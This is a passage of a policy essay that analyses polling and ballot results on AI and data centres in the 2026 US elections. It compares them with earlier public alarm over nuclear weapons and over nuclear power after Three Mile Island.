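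Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is fair for South Carolina, but Bores also lost, even though Public First had spent far more on him than Leading the Future spent on Graham. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of Leading the Future's main donors, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

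Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and attributes this to the public's growing dislike of the industry. Supporting safe incumbents would make sense anyway, since they will be in Congress whatever the national mood. But Andrews had given the industry reason to fear that its open support could hurt a candidate.

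### Data centres on the ballot

In February, councillors in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 rural acres to allow data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and in November about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through over the summer.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 local measures on data centres in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) uses Ballotpedia's narrower count, in which that side won 40 of 41. Lundry also calculated the average vote for restriction by type of measure.

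| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Planning procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51 |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for data centres and passed with 87 percent of the vote. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

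These towns are not a fair sample of the country. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a developer has a plan or opponents have organised, and the 47 measures together drew only about 260,000 votes. But national polls also found opposition, with 76 percent of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls against a data centre in their community. The networks have traditionally shared much of their exit polling, so the matching figures may not be independent. Opposition was 87 percent among Democrats, 78 percent among independents and 62 percent among Republicans.

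Later in the month, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found considerably less opposition. Some of the opposition may also be loosely held. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers.

Voters' main worry about data centres is their electricity bills. A data centre can use as much power as a small city, and if the local utility has to build new lines or power stations to supply it, other customers may share the cost. A University of Houston poll cited by Lundry found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Others worry about water, which many data centres use for cooling, and about the loss of farmland.

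Campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, in 137 races, according to a memo from the advocacy group Climate Power cited in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. The total is about four times what the AI super PACs spent on everything, though it presumably includes the full cost of advertisements that mentioned data centres only briefly.

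*Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026) reported that both parties used the issue to attack their opponents. In Ohio, Brown's advertisements called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly warned in an August memo that data centres were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, promised a temporary halt to data centre approvals and beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

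Voters were harder to persuade with advertisements in favour of AI. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, although the group had spent little on the race.

### Safety concern or a separate grievance?

New Jersey voters are more opposed to data centres the closer they would be to home. In a Stockton University poll, they split 40 to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed having them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed having them in their own town. At least 25 points of the local opposition therefore come from something about living nearby. This suggests that fear of advanced AI is not the main reason people oppose data centres, since a dangerous model trained in Ohio would threaten someone in New Jersey just as much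 as one trained down the road.

Polling also suggests that most of the opposition to data centres is about something other than AI. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and asked what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first, at 23 percent, followed by AI harms and strain on the power grid, at 15 percent each, and water use, at 13 percent. "AI harms" could mean job losses as easily as loss of control over AI, so probably fewer than 15 percent were thinking about catastrophe. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer voters to worry about problems a company can pay to fix, but the result is consistent with the issues Andrews and Brown chose to talk about.

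Still, data centres seem to stand for AI in general to some voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". According to Mills, some participants wondered whether the buildings would lead to more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters' anger came more from a feeling that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control than from any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, but he didn't think their complaints about bills and water were irrational.

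People can feel powerless without fearing that an AI system will escape human control. A resident of Wilmington who wants a say over nearby farmland may have no opinion on whether Anthropic should let evaluators inspect its models. TrueDot found that 28 percent of voters said politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent said the data centres themselves had.

Many voters are also concerned about superintelligence, and pollsters can measure that concern separately. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it. Many opponents of superintelligence presumably oppose data centres too, since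 both positions are popular, but that overlap doesn't show that one view causes the other.

The two causes also need different policies. If data centre operators pay for their own electricity and use less water, the main complaints against data centres become much weaker, but companies can still train the same models. A local ban slows AI development only if developers can't easily build somewhere else. Safety groups can benefit from the anger at data centres, because it has made politicians more willing to oppose the industry. But a politician can satisfy most of the angry voters without passing any safety rules.

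### Did AI change how people voted?

Pollsters asked about AI and data centres in several ways around the election, with very different results.

| Question | Poll | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote for Congress | NBC exit poll | 56 |
| AI data centres were a crucial factor | AP Voter Poll | About 25 |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | NBC, October | 3 |
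| Data centres were the most important issue in my vote | TrueDot, October | 3 |
| AI was what drove my vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1 |

Christian Britschgi's *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) relies on the first figure. It argues that even 3 percent is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centres fed a wider anger about prices. But in the same NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Voters could choose as many factors as they liked, and most chose several.

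TrueDot tested how much the wording matters by randomly dividing its sample in two. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes got the follow-up question. In that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them. Apparently many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did. NBC's 56 percent may be too high for the same reason.

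Even 33 percent would not mean that a third of voters changed sides. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but most would have done so even if the issue had changed no votes. Suppose 53 of every 100 voters are Democrats and 44 are Republicans, and all vote for their own party. Based on the CBS figures for opposition by party, about 46 of the Democrats and 27 of the Republicans would oppose a local data centre. So 63 percent of those 73 opponents would vote Democratic out of party loyalty alone.

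Those vote shares come from the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters that put Democrats ahead by 53 to 44 percent in the House. In the same survey, 38 percent approved of Trump's performance and 60 percent disapproved. Republicans had won the national House vote by just under three points in 2024, so the survey implies a swing of nearly 12 points. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covers a poll of about 80,000 people, roughly four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

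A swing that large explains much of what happened, even if data centres had no effect. Brown lost his Senate seat by almost four points in 2024 and won by about five in 2026, an improvement of roughly nine points. That is less than the national swing, even though his party had made data centres a central issue in the state. The comparison is crude, because Brown was the incumbent in 2024 and faced a different opponent, but it gives no sign that the issue brought him an additional gain.

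South Carolina is harder to explain this way. Trump carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so an average swing would not have been enough for Andrews. Data centres may have helped her. But Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points, and AI groups spent only $81,000 there. Some states moved further than others, and there are many possible reasons.

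A comparison of races across the country is more useful than the results from any single state. Reason cites an analysis of advertising data which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could no longer distinguish themselves on the issue. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these advertisements. The analysis is still a reason to doubt that the issue won many votes.

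Democrats seem to have gained an advantage with voters on data centres. Climate Power's memo cites a Hart Research exit poll of battleground districts in which voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, whereas neither party had led in August. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose which results to publish. No one has shown that the lead extends to AI as a whole. In September, AP-NORC found that nearly equal shares of people trusted each party to handle AI, and a larger share trusted neither.

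No major exit poll separated fear of advanced AI from opposition to data centres. The 56 percent in the NBC poll includes both, along with people worried about their jobs. The September warnings could have changed some votes without showing up in these figures. But only 1 to 3 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their main issue, and most of the campaigning was about electricity bills, so the number who based their vote on extinction risk must have been very small.

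### After the vote

Voters wanted action on AI even though it had not decided their votes. After the election, Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Buchanan reported that people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The most detailed proposals since then have been about electricity. Climate Power, in a memo of November 23, urged the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to make technology companies pay for the power and grid connections they need, supply new data centres with new clean energy, and give communities a real say over projects. It also urged Congress to investigate the Trump administration's tax breaks and pollution exemptions for data centres. None of these measures would require companies to test AI models before releasing them.

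Governors can act sooner than Congress. At least 14 sitting Democratic governors have acted or proposed rules to make data centres use clean energy and cover their own costs, according to the memo, and nine newly elected ones have promised similar steps. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia are setting terms for the industry's growth rather than trying to stop it. Shapiro, who won another term after becoming more sceptical of data centres during the campaign, has set standards for permits. Spanberger's plan gives data centres priority access to the grid if they invest in clean power.

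Some people now want broader rules. At a *Newsweek* event a week after the election, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not existential risk, and suggested testing before release and mandatory incident reports. Mamo opposed a national ban on data centres because some areas want the investment. He also admitted he had no good answer for workers who fear losing their jobs.

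When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control which bills come to a vote, so a bill that overrides state AI laws and offers little in return now has poor prospects. House Democrats rejected even the compromise draft of June 2026 within hours. A strict safety law also faces obstacles, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto anything that passes. He called the danger a hoax in September, and Reason describes him as perhaps the only national politician who still praises data centres. Unless he changes his mind, supporters of a strict law would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which would require many Republican votes.

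## Nuclear weapons, from the test ban to the freeze

The alarm over AI is too recent for anyone to know how long it will last, but older alarms about technology have ended. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people but the danger has stayed hypothetical for nearly everyone. Americans became alarmed about nuclear weapons twice within 30 years. From the mid-1950s to 1963 they feared war and the fallout from nuclear tests, and from about 1980 to 1984 millions backed a campaign to freeze the arms race.

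### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 the United States tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell across 7,000 square miles and on a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles from the test site, and one of the crew died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fear of fallout then spread to the United States. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a by-product of the explosions that collects in bone, began to appear in wheat and milk. Scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

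People also had reason to fear war. Schoolchildren practised air-raid drills, and in 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for an attack. His administration gave out 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war.

The most important campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), announced itself in November 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement. SANE relied on famous names, and one of its advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In 1961 the grassroots movement Women Strike for Peace drew 50,000 women to demonstrations in 60 cities.

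In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, a level that AI has never approached. But when pollsters asked open-ended questions about the main problems or election issues, only 1 to 5 percent of people mentioned nuclear testing, the campaign's target (Graham 1989, *The Politics of Failure*).

Graham also found that opinion on testing depended on what the Soviet Union would do. In 1955 and 1956, pollsters asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests. They then asked those who said no whether they would like an agreement under which all countries stopped. The combined answers were as follows.

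| View | Share (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The United States should stop its tests | 15 |
| It should stop only if other countries agree to stop too | 50 |
| It should go on testing, with no agreement | 27 |
| No opinion | 8 |

Sixty-five percent could accept a mutual ban, but only 15 percent wanted their own country to stop testing whatever other countries did. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, missed this difference when he called for an end to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. President Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided.

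The United States and the Soviet Union informally suspended testing in 1958, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. On August 5, 1963, American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. The Senate approved the treaty in September, 80 to 19.

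Graham disputes the claim, made in most histories, that public fear of fallout led to the treaty. Only about 10 to 20 percent of people gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a treaty, and in 1961 a majority thought the air did not yet contain enough radiation to be dangerous. In Graham's account, the missile crisis finally pushed Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to agree. Polls then showed such strong support for the treaty that hostile senators saw nothing to gain from a long fight.

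This argument is persuasive about voters, but Graham accepts that the fallout controversy started the public debate. The controversy also pushed Eisenhower to take smaller steps, such as removing radiation safety from the supervision of the agency that developed the weapons. An alarmed minority seems to have made testing a political issue before a calmer majority made it politically safe to vote for the treaty.

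### The quiet after 1963

Interest collapsed within months. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, attracted 25 delegates in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen from 64 to 16 percent. When Gallup asked people in 1969 for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned nuclear war. Even concern about the missile crisis had faded quickly. Smith reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* that the share naming Cuba as the most important problem fell from 31 percent after the settlement to 3 percent by September 1963.

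Meanwhile, the arms race sped up. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five before, and engineers learned to fit a missile with as many as 16 warheads, each aimed at its own target.

Boyer gave several reasons why Americans worried less even as the weapons improved. The treaty and later agreements looked like progress, and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television to show, so the danger became abstract. Officials improved nuclear technology's image by promoting the "peaceful atom", above all cheap electricity from reactors. Strategists offered the theory of deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other is certain to retaliate. Finally, the Vietnam War drew activists away. SANE's board decided in 1966 that the war had to come first, and many younger radicals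 thought the older peace groups were timid and wanted nothing to do with them.

The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, and the reactor programme gained momentum only in the middle of the decade. The treaty and the thaw with Moscow therefore best explain the initial drop in interest, although one student group in Wisconsin had already switched to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted. Vietnam better explains why interest stayed low for so long.

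Public interest in nuclear weapons fell after people had been given a partial solution that required almost no sacrifice from them, whereas in Downs's cycle interest falls as people realise how much they would have to sacrifice for a solution.

Boyer was less satisfied with the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea of "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face. Numbing may well happen, but a permanent human tendency cannot explain why alarm rose in the 1950s, fell in the 1960s and rose again around 1980.

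The psychologist Susan Fiske presented evidence that complicates Boyer's story of activism and apathy in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). Drawing on more than 50 studies, she concluded that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades. They thought it was fairly unlikely and expected it to destroy everything. The one major change was that people had become more pessimistic about surviving, with about 40 percent rating their own chances as poor in the 1950s and about 70 percent by the 1980s.

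Boyer and Fiske measured different things, so their accounts are compatible. Boyer tracked activism, magazine articles and nuclear war's rank among national problems, all of which fell sharply. Fiske looked at what people said when asked about nuclear war. Americans remained concerned through the quiet years even as the issue lost priority and attention, so "apathy" describes their behavior more accurately than their beliefs.

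### The freeze campaign

By the end of the 1970s, the public no longer felt reassured. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the SALT II arms treaty stalled in the Senate, and NATO agreed to put new American missiles in Europe. Peace Magazine points out that the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to return to campaigning against nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 promising a military build-up, and some of his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

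Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, had a proposal ready. A book extract published by Macmillan traces her approach to an early job as a typist, where she learned how test ban talks had broken down. The Americans had insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three, and Forsberg wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

In December 1979, Forsberg told a meeting of peace groups that most Americans would support them if they asked both superpowers, not just the United States, to stop the arms race. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published the following April, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Facing South (1982) noted that she deliberately kept the idea simple and left harder questions, such as how to reverse the arms race, for later negotiations.

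The campaign grew through local votes. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze, and according to WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, most towns in the area voted for Reagan the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people marched and rallied in New York, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, while Macmillan's textbook extract *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* gives 750,000. Either figure would make the rally the largest political demonstration the country had seen.

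That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. By Nuclear Watch New Mexico's count, about 18 million people voted, 10.7 million of them (60 percent) in favour. In five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent, with 20 percent opposed. The ballots did not cover the whole country, which could explain some of the gap between the vote and the polls, but some support may also have weakened when voters heard the opposing case.

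Congress was more divided. The House narrowly rejected an immediate freeze in 1982, then passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with a vote in December 1982 that held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. But the House voted to release money for the MX in the same month that it endorsed a freeze.

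Fear of war was widespread by the end of 1983. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* cites Gallup polls from that time in which 52 percent of Americans saw at least a 50 percent chance of a world war within ten years.

### Why large majorities did not produce a freeze

Public support for the freeze passed 70 percent, but the freeze never happened. Graham concluded from his study of earlier arms control debates that the political system does what the public wants once support reaches that level. One difference from the test ban is that Kennedy wanted the ban, whereas Reagan opposed a freeze, and only a president can negotiate with another country. The ballot measures could not bind Reagan. Towns have more power over data centres than they had over missiles, because they can stop a data centre by rezoning land.

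Reagan's administration also fought back. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who were to travel the country and speak against the freeze. In November 1982, Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it, but the charge had some effect. In a poll for TIME, 39 percent agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders.

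At the same time, Reagan moved towards the protesters. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. The proposal let him argue that he wanted to cut arsenals while his opponents would only keep them as they were.

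In March 1983, Reagan proposed research into a defence that could stop Soviet missiles in flight, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Scientists doubted it would work, but *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* treats the plan as a new problem for campaigners. The plan offered Americans an escape from the danger without having to trust Moscow. Polls that Graham collected suggest the public knew little about the subject, since about 75 percent wrongly believed the country already had a fairly effective missile defence.

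Fiske found that 77 percent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and very few wrote letters, gave money or joined a group. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Fiske compared them to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, who was afraid when asked about it but otherwise lived normally. Fiske suggested that people had little reason to act because they did not expect their actions to make a difference.

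Fear may still have affected private decisions. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War* reports surveys from 1990 in which people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save money. The study compared different people at one time, so another factor, such as general pessimism, could explain both their fear and their lack of saving.

Some people supported both Reagan and a freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of his arms policies and would also support a verified freeze. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan carried 49 states. Voters had many reasons to re-elect him, including a growing economy, so the result is weak evidence of their views on the freeze. But it kept a president who would not negotiate a freeze in office for another four years.

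News coverage had already fallen after 1983, despite two attempts that year to make the danger vivid. In October, the astronomer Carl Sagan described in *Parade* magazine how a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Three weeks later, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Powell (2023) suggests the article and film did little to increase fear of war, perhaps because most people already expected the worst. Weigel (1987), a conservative critic, accused Sagan of politicising science and thought such a "politics of fear" would eventually damage public debate.

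The campaign also had internal problems, according to the International Disarmament Institute. In 1987 it merged with SANE, and the combined group, now called Peace Action, still campaigns for disarmament.

### The dispute over the 1987 treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives the freeze and its European allies much of the credit. He argues that protest changed first Reagan's language and then his policy. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader at the time and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of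 antiwar groups, doctors and scientists.

The remark to Shultz is good evidence, because Reagan made it in private and connected his plan to political pressure. Gorbachev's tribute is weaker evidence, because he could flatter Western peace groups in public without giving anything up.

Other historians believe that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons all along and needed no movement to persuade him. He had proposed eliminating the intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze gained broad national support, though large protests in Europe had already worried his administration. Reagan's defenders also argue that the Soviets agreed to give up their missiles only because NATO had deployed its own, a deployment that a freeze in 1982 would have prevented.

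The freeze movement had also largely faded from public view by the time the two leaders signed the treaty. Its influence is easier to see in 1982 and 1983, when it made arms talks politically useful to a president who had opposed every earlier arms control agreement. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made a treaty possible. Nobody can show that the two governments needed the American campaign to reach one.

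By 1989, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years had fallen from 52 to 29 percent. The decline was largely reasonable, because relations between the superpowers had improved. Boyer similarly allows that fear had reason to fade in the 1960s, since it depends on how likely people think the weapons are to be used as well as on how many there are, and war did seem less likely after 1963. But the weapons remained in both periods, and a new crisis could have made war likely again at short notice, so a decline in public fear is not evidence that a threat has passed.

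Nuclear weapons have stayed low among Americans' worries since then. In 2016, FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* described the threat as significant and growing, yet found that it ranked exceptionally low among the public's concerns. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, still describes the public as thinking little about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. In a recent joint statement quoted by Mian (2026), 95 countries that have signed a treaty banning the weapons warned of "further expansion and modernization of nuclear arsenals" and of a potentially devastating new arms race.

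## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The reactors that officials had promoted as the "peaceful atom" began to cause alarm in the 1970s. The worst moment came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pollsters had already been asking about nuclear power for years, so the accident is a good test of how much a single event changes public opinion.

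### The accident and the film

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that sent water to the reactor's steam generators failed. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated.

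The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, reports that most later studies of cancer rates also found none, though a team at the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997. During the accident, officials spent five days debating a general evacuation without knowing that much of the core had melted.

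The thriller *The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 cinemas twelve days before the accident. In the film, a television reporter witnesses a near-accident at a reactor, and a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. The film and the accident came so close together that no poll can separate their effects.

### Opinion before and after

Public opinion had turned against having a nuclear plant nearby before Three Mile Island. A common account, given in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, is that support was falling but stayed well above 50 percent until the accident, which is roughly right for nuclear power in general. The table combines percentages from Walker, Gallup and Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls.

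| Answer | Pollster | Before the accident | April 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For building more plants | New York Times–CBS | 69 (July 1977) | 46 |
| For building more plants | Harris | 57 (October 1978) | 52 |
| Against a plant in my community | New York Times–CBS | 33 (July 1977) | 56 |
| Against a plant in my community | Harris | 56 (October 1978) | – |
| Against a plant in my area | Gallup | 45 (June 1976) | 60 |

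Much of the rise in local opposition attributed to the accident probably happened before it. New York Times–CBS polls found opposition 23 points higher after the accident than in their earlier poll, but Harris had already found 56 percent opposed six months before the accident, about the same as the later Times–CBS figure. Pollsters' methods differ, so the match may be partly luck.

Several things had turned people against nuclear power. The fallout controversy had left many afraid of even low doses of radiation, and in the early 1970s critics publicised doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. By one estimate Walker cites, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 percent between 1972 and 1976. Some of the fear was mistaken, as in 1975, when 39 percent of people told Harris that a failure at a power plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion". Voters in seven states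 rejected limits on nuclear power in 1976, but 63 percent of Montana voters approved them in 1978.

In the months after the accident, Harris also repeated its question about building more plants. Supporters had outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident. Resources for the Future reports that this lead shrank to 1 point shortly afterwards, then recovered to 19 by August as the story left the headlines. Petrol shortages that summer may have contributed to the recovery. In October and November, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, two polls found more people opposed than in favour. By January 1980, supporters led again, by 12 points. Evidently, an official report could reduce support for a while even without a new accident.

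The accident hardly changed what people said about safety. A week later, 67 percent told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 percent in October 1978. The share who called them "very safe" fell by 5 points, but the share who said "not so safe" rose by only 2. Resources for the Future suggests that each side found support for its view in the same events. Supporters saw that nobody had been hurt and that emergency systems had worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42 percent said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42 percent said it made no difference.

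Many people's views changed with what pollsters told them about safety. Across 12 questions about building more plants, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on the safety assurances in the question. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a pause until the safety questions were answered, but only 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently.

### The commission and the new rules

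President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commissioners found that a similar chain of events had begun at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977, but an operator had closed a valve in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had effectively warned other plants. The commissioners concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and they recommended replacing its five-member leadership with a single administrator. A proposal to recommend a moratorium on new construction permits fell just short of a majority. Ralph Nader, the best-known critic of nuclear power, said the report had "no teeth".

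Carter kept the NRC's structure but replaced its chairman. He called nuclear power "an energy source of last resort" but said the country could not abandon it. The NRC paused licensing while it worked out reforms, then required better operator training, direct telephone lines from every plant and more inspectors on site. From August 1980, it would not license a new plant to operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. State and local governments could therefore obstruct a plant by refusing to help plan for an accident.

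The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities had already decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which opened in January 1980 with $11 million a year in funding from them. It inspects and rates plants, and relies on other companies to shame poor performers. The companies had good reason to cooperate because a serious accident at one plant could ruin all of them.

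In 1987, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were found to be routinely sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, pressed the utility's board into replacing its chief executive. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also shut the plant for two years, so the case doesn't show that an industry can police itself without a regulator. Across the industry, nuclear plants produced power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s and 70 percent a decade later, and the number of safety system failures fell.

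### Did the accident or the cost stop new reactors?

American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973, a record, but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. The oil embargo of 1973 had pushed up fuel prices and inflation, which made borrowing for construction expensive. A weak economy also slowed growth in electricity demand. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of their 191 nuclear projects and cancelled another 9. A year before the accident, *Business Week* warned that the industry might "collapse altogether".

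Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak*, gave more weight to politics, arguing that activists, concerned citizens and especially the mass media had taken over decisions that professionals once made. Activists did delay some plants before 1979, and *Forbes* credited them in 1975 with slowing the industry's expansion. But utilities were cutting back on coal plants at the same time, which opposition to nuclear power can't explain. They cut back further on nuclear plants because reactors cost more to build.

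After the accident, cost and politics are harder to separate. The NRC's new rules added to the cost of unfinished plants, and longer construction meant utilities paid more interest. By early 1985, utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly complete. Walker attributes the cancellations to falling demand, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and, in some cases, very poor construction. The accident therefore did not start the slump, but it made a recovery much less likely. About two decades later, the sociologist Eugene Rosa noted in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that no American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978.

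Utilities still finished many of the plants they had begun. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows that the number of American reactors peaked at 111 in 1990, and that 44 of the 94 now in use started up in the 1980s.

### Chernobyl and the quiet years

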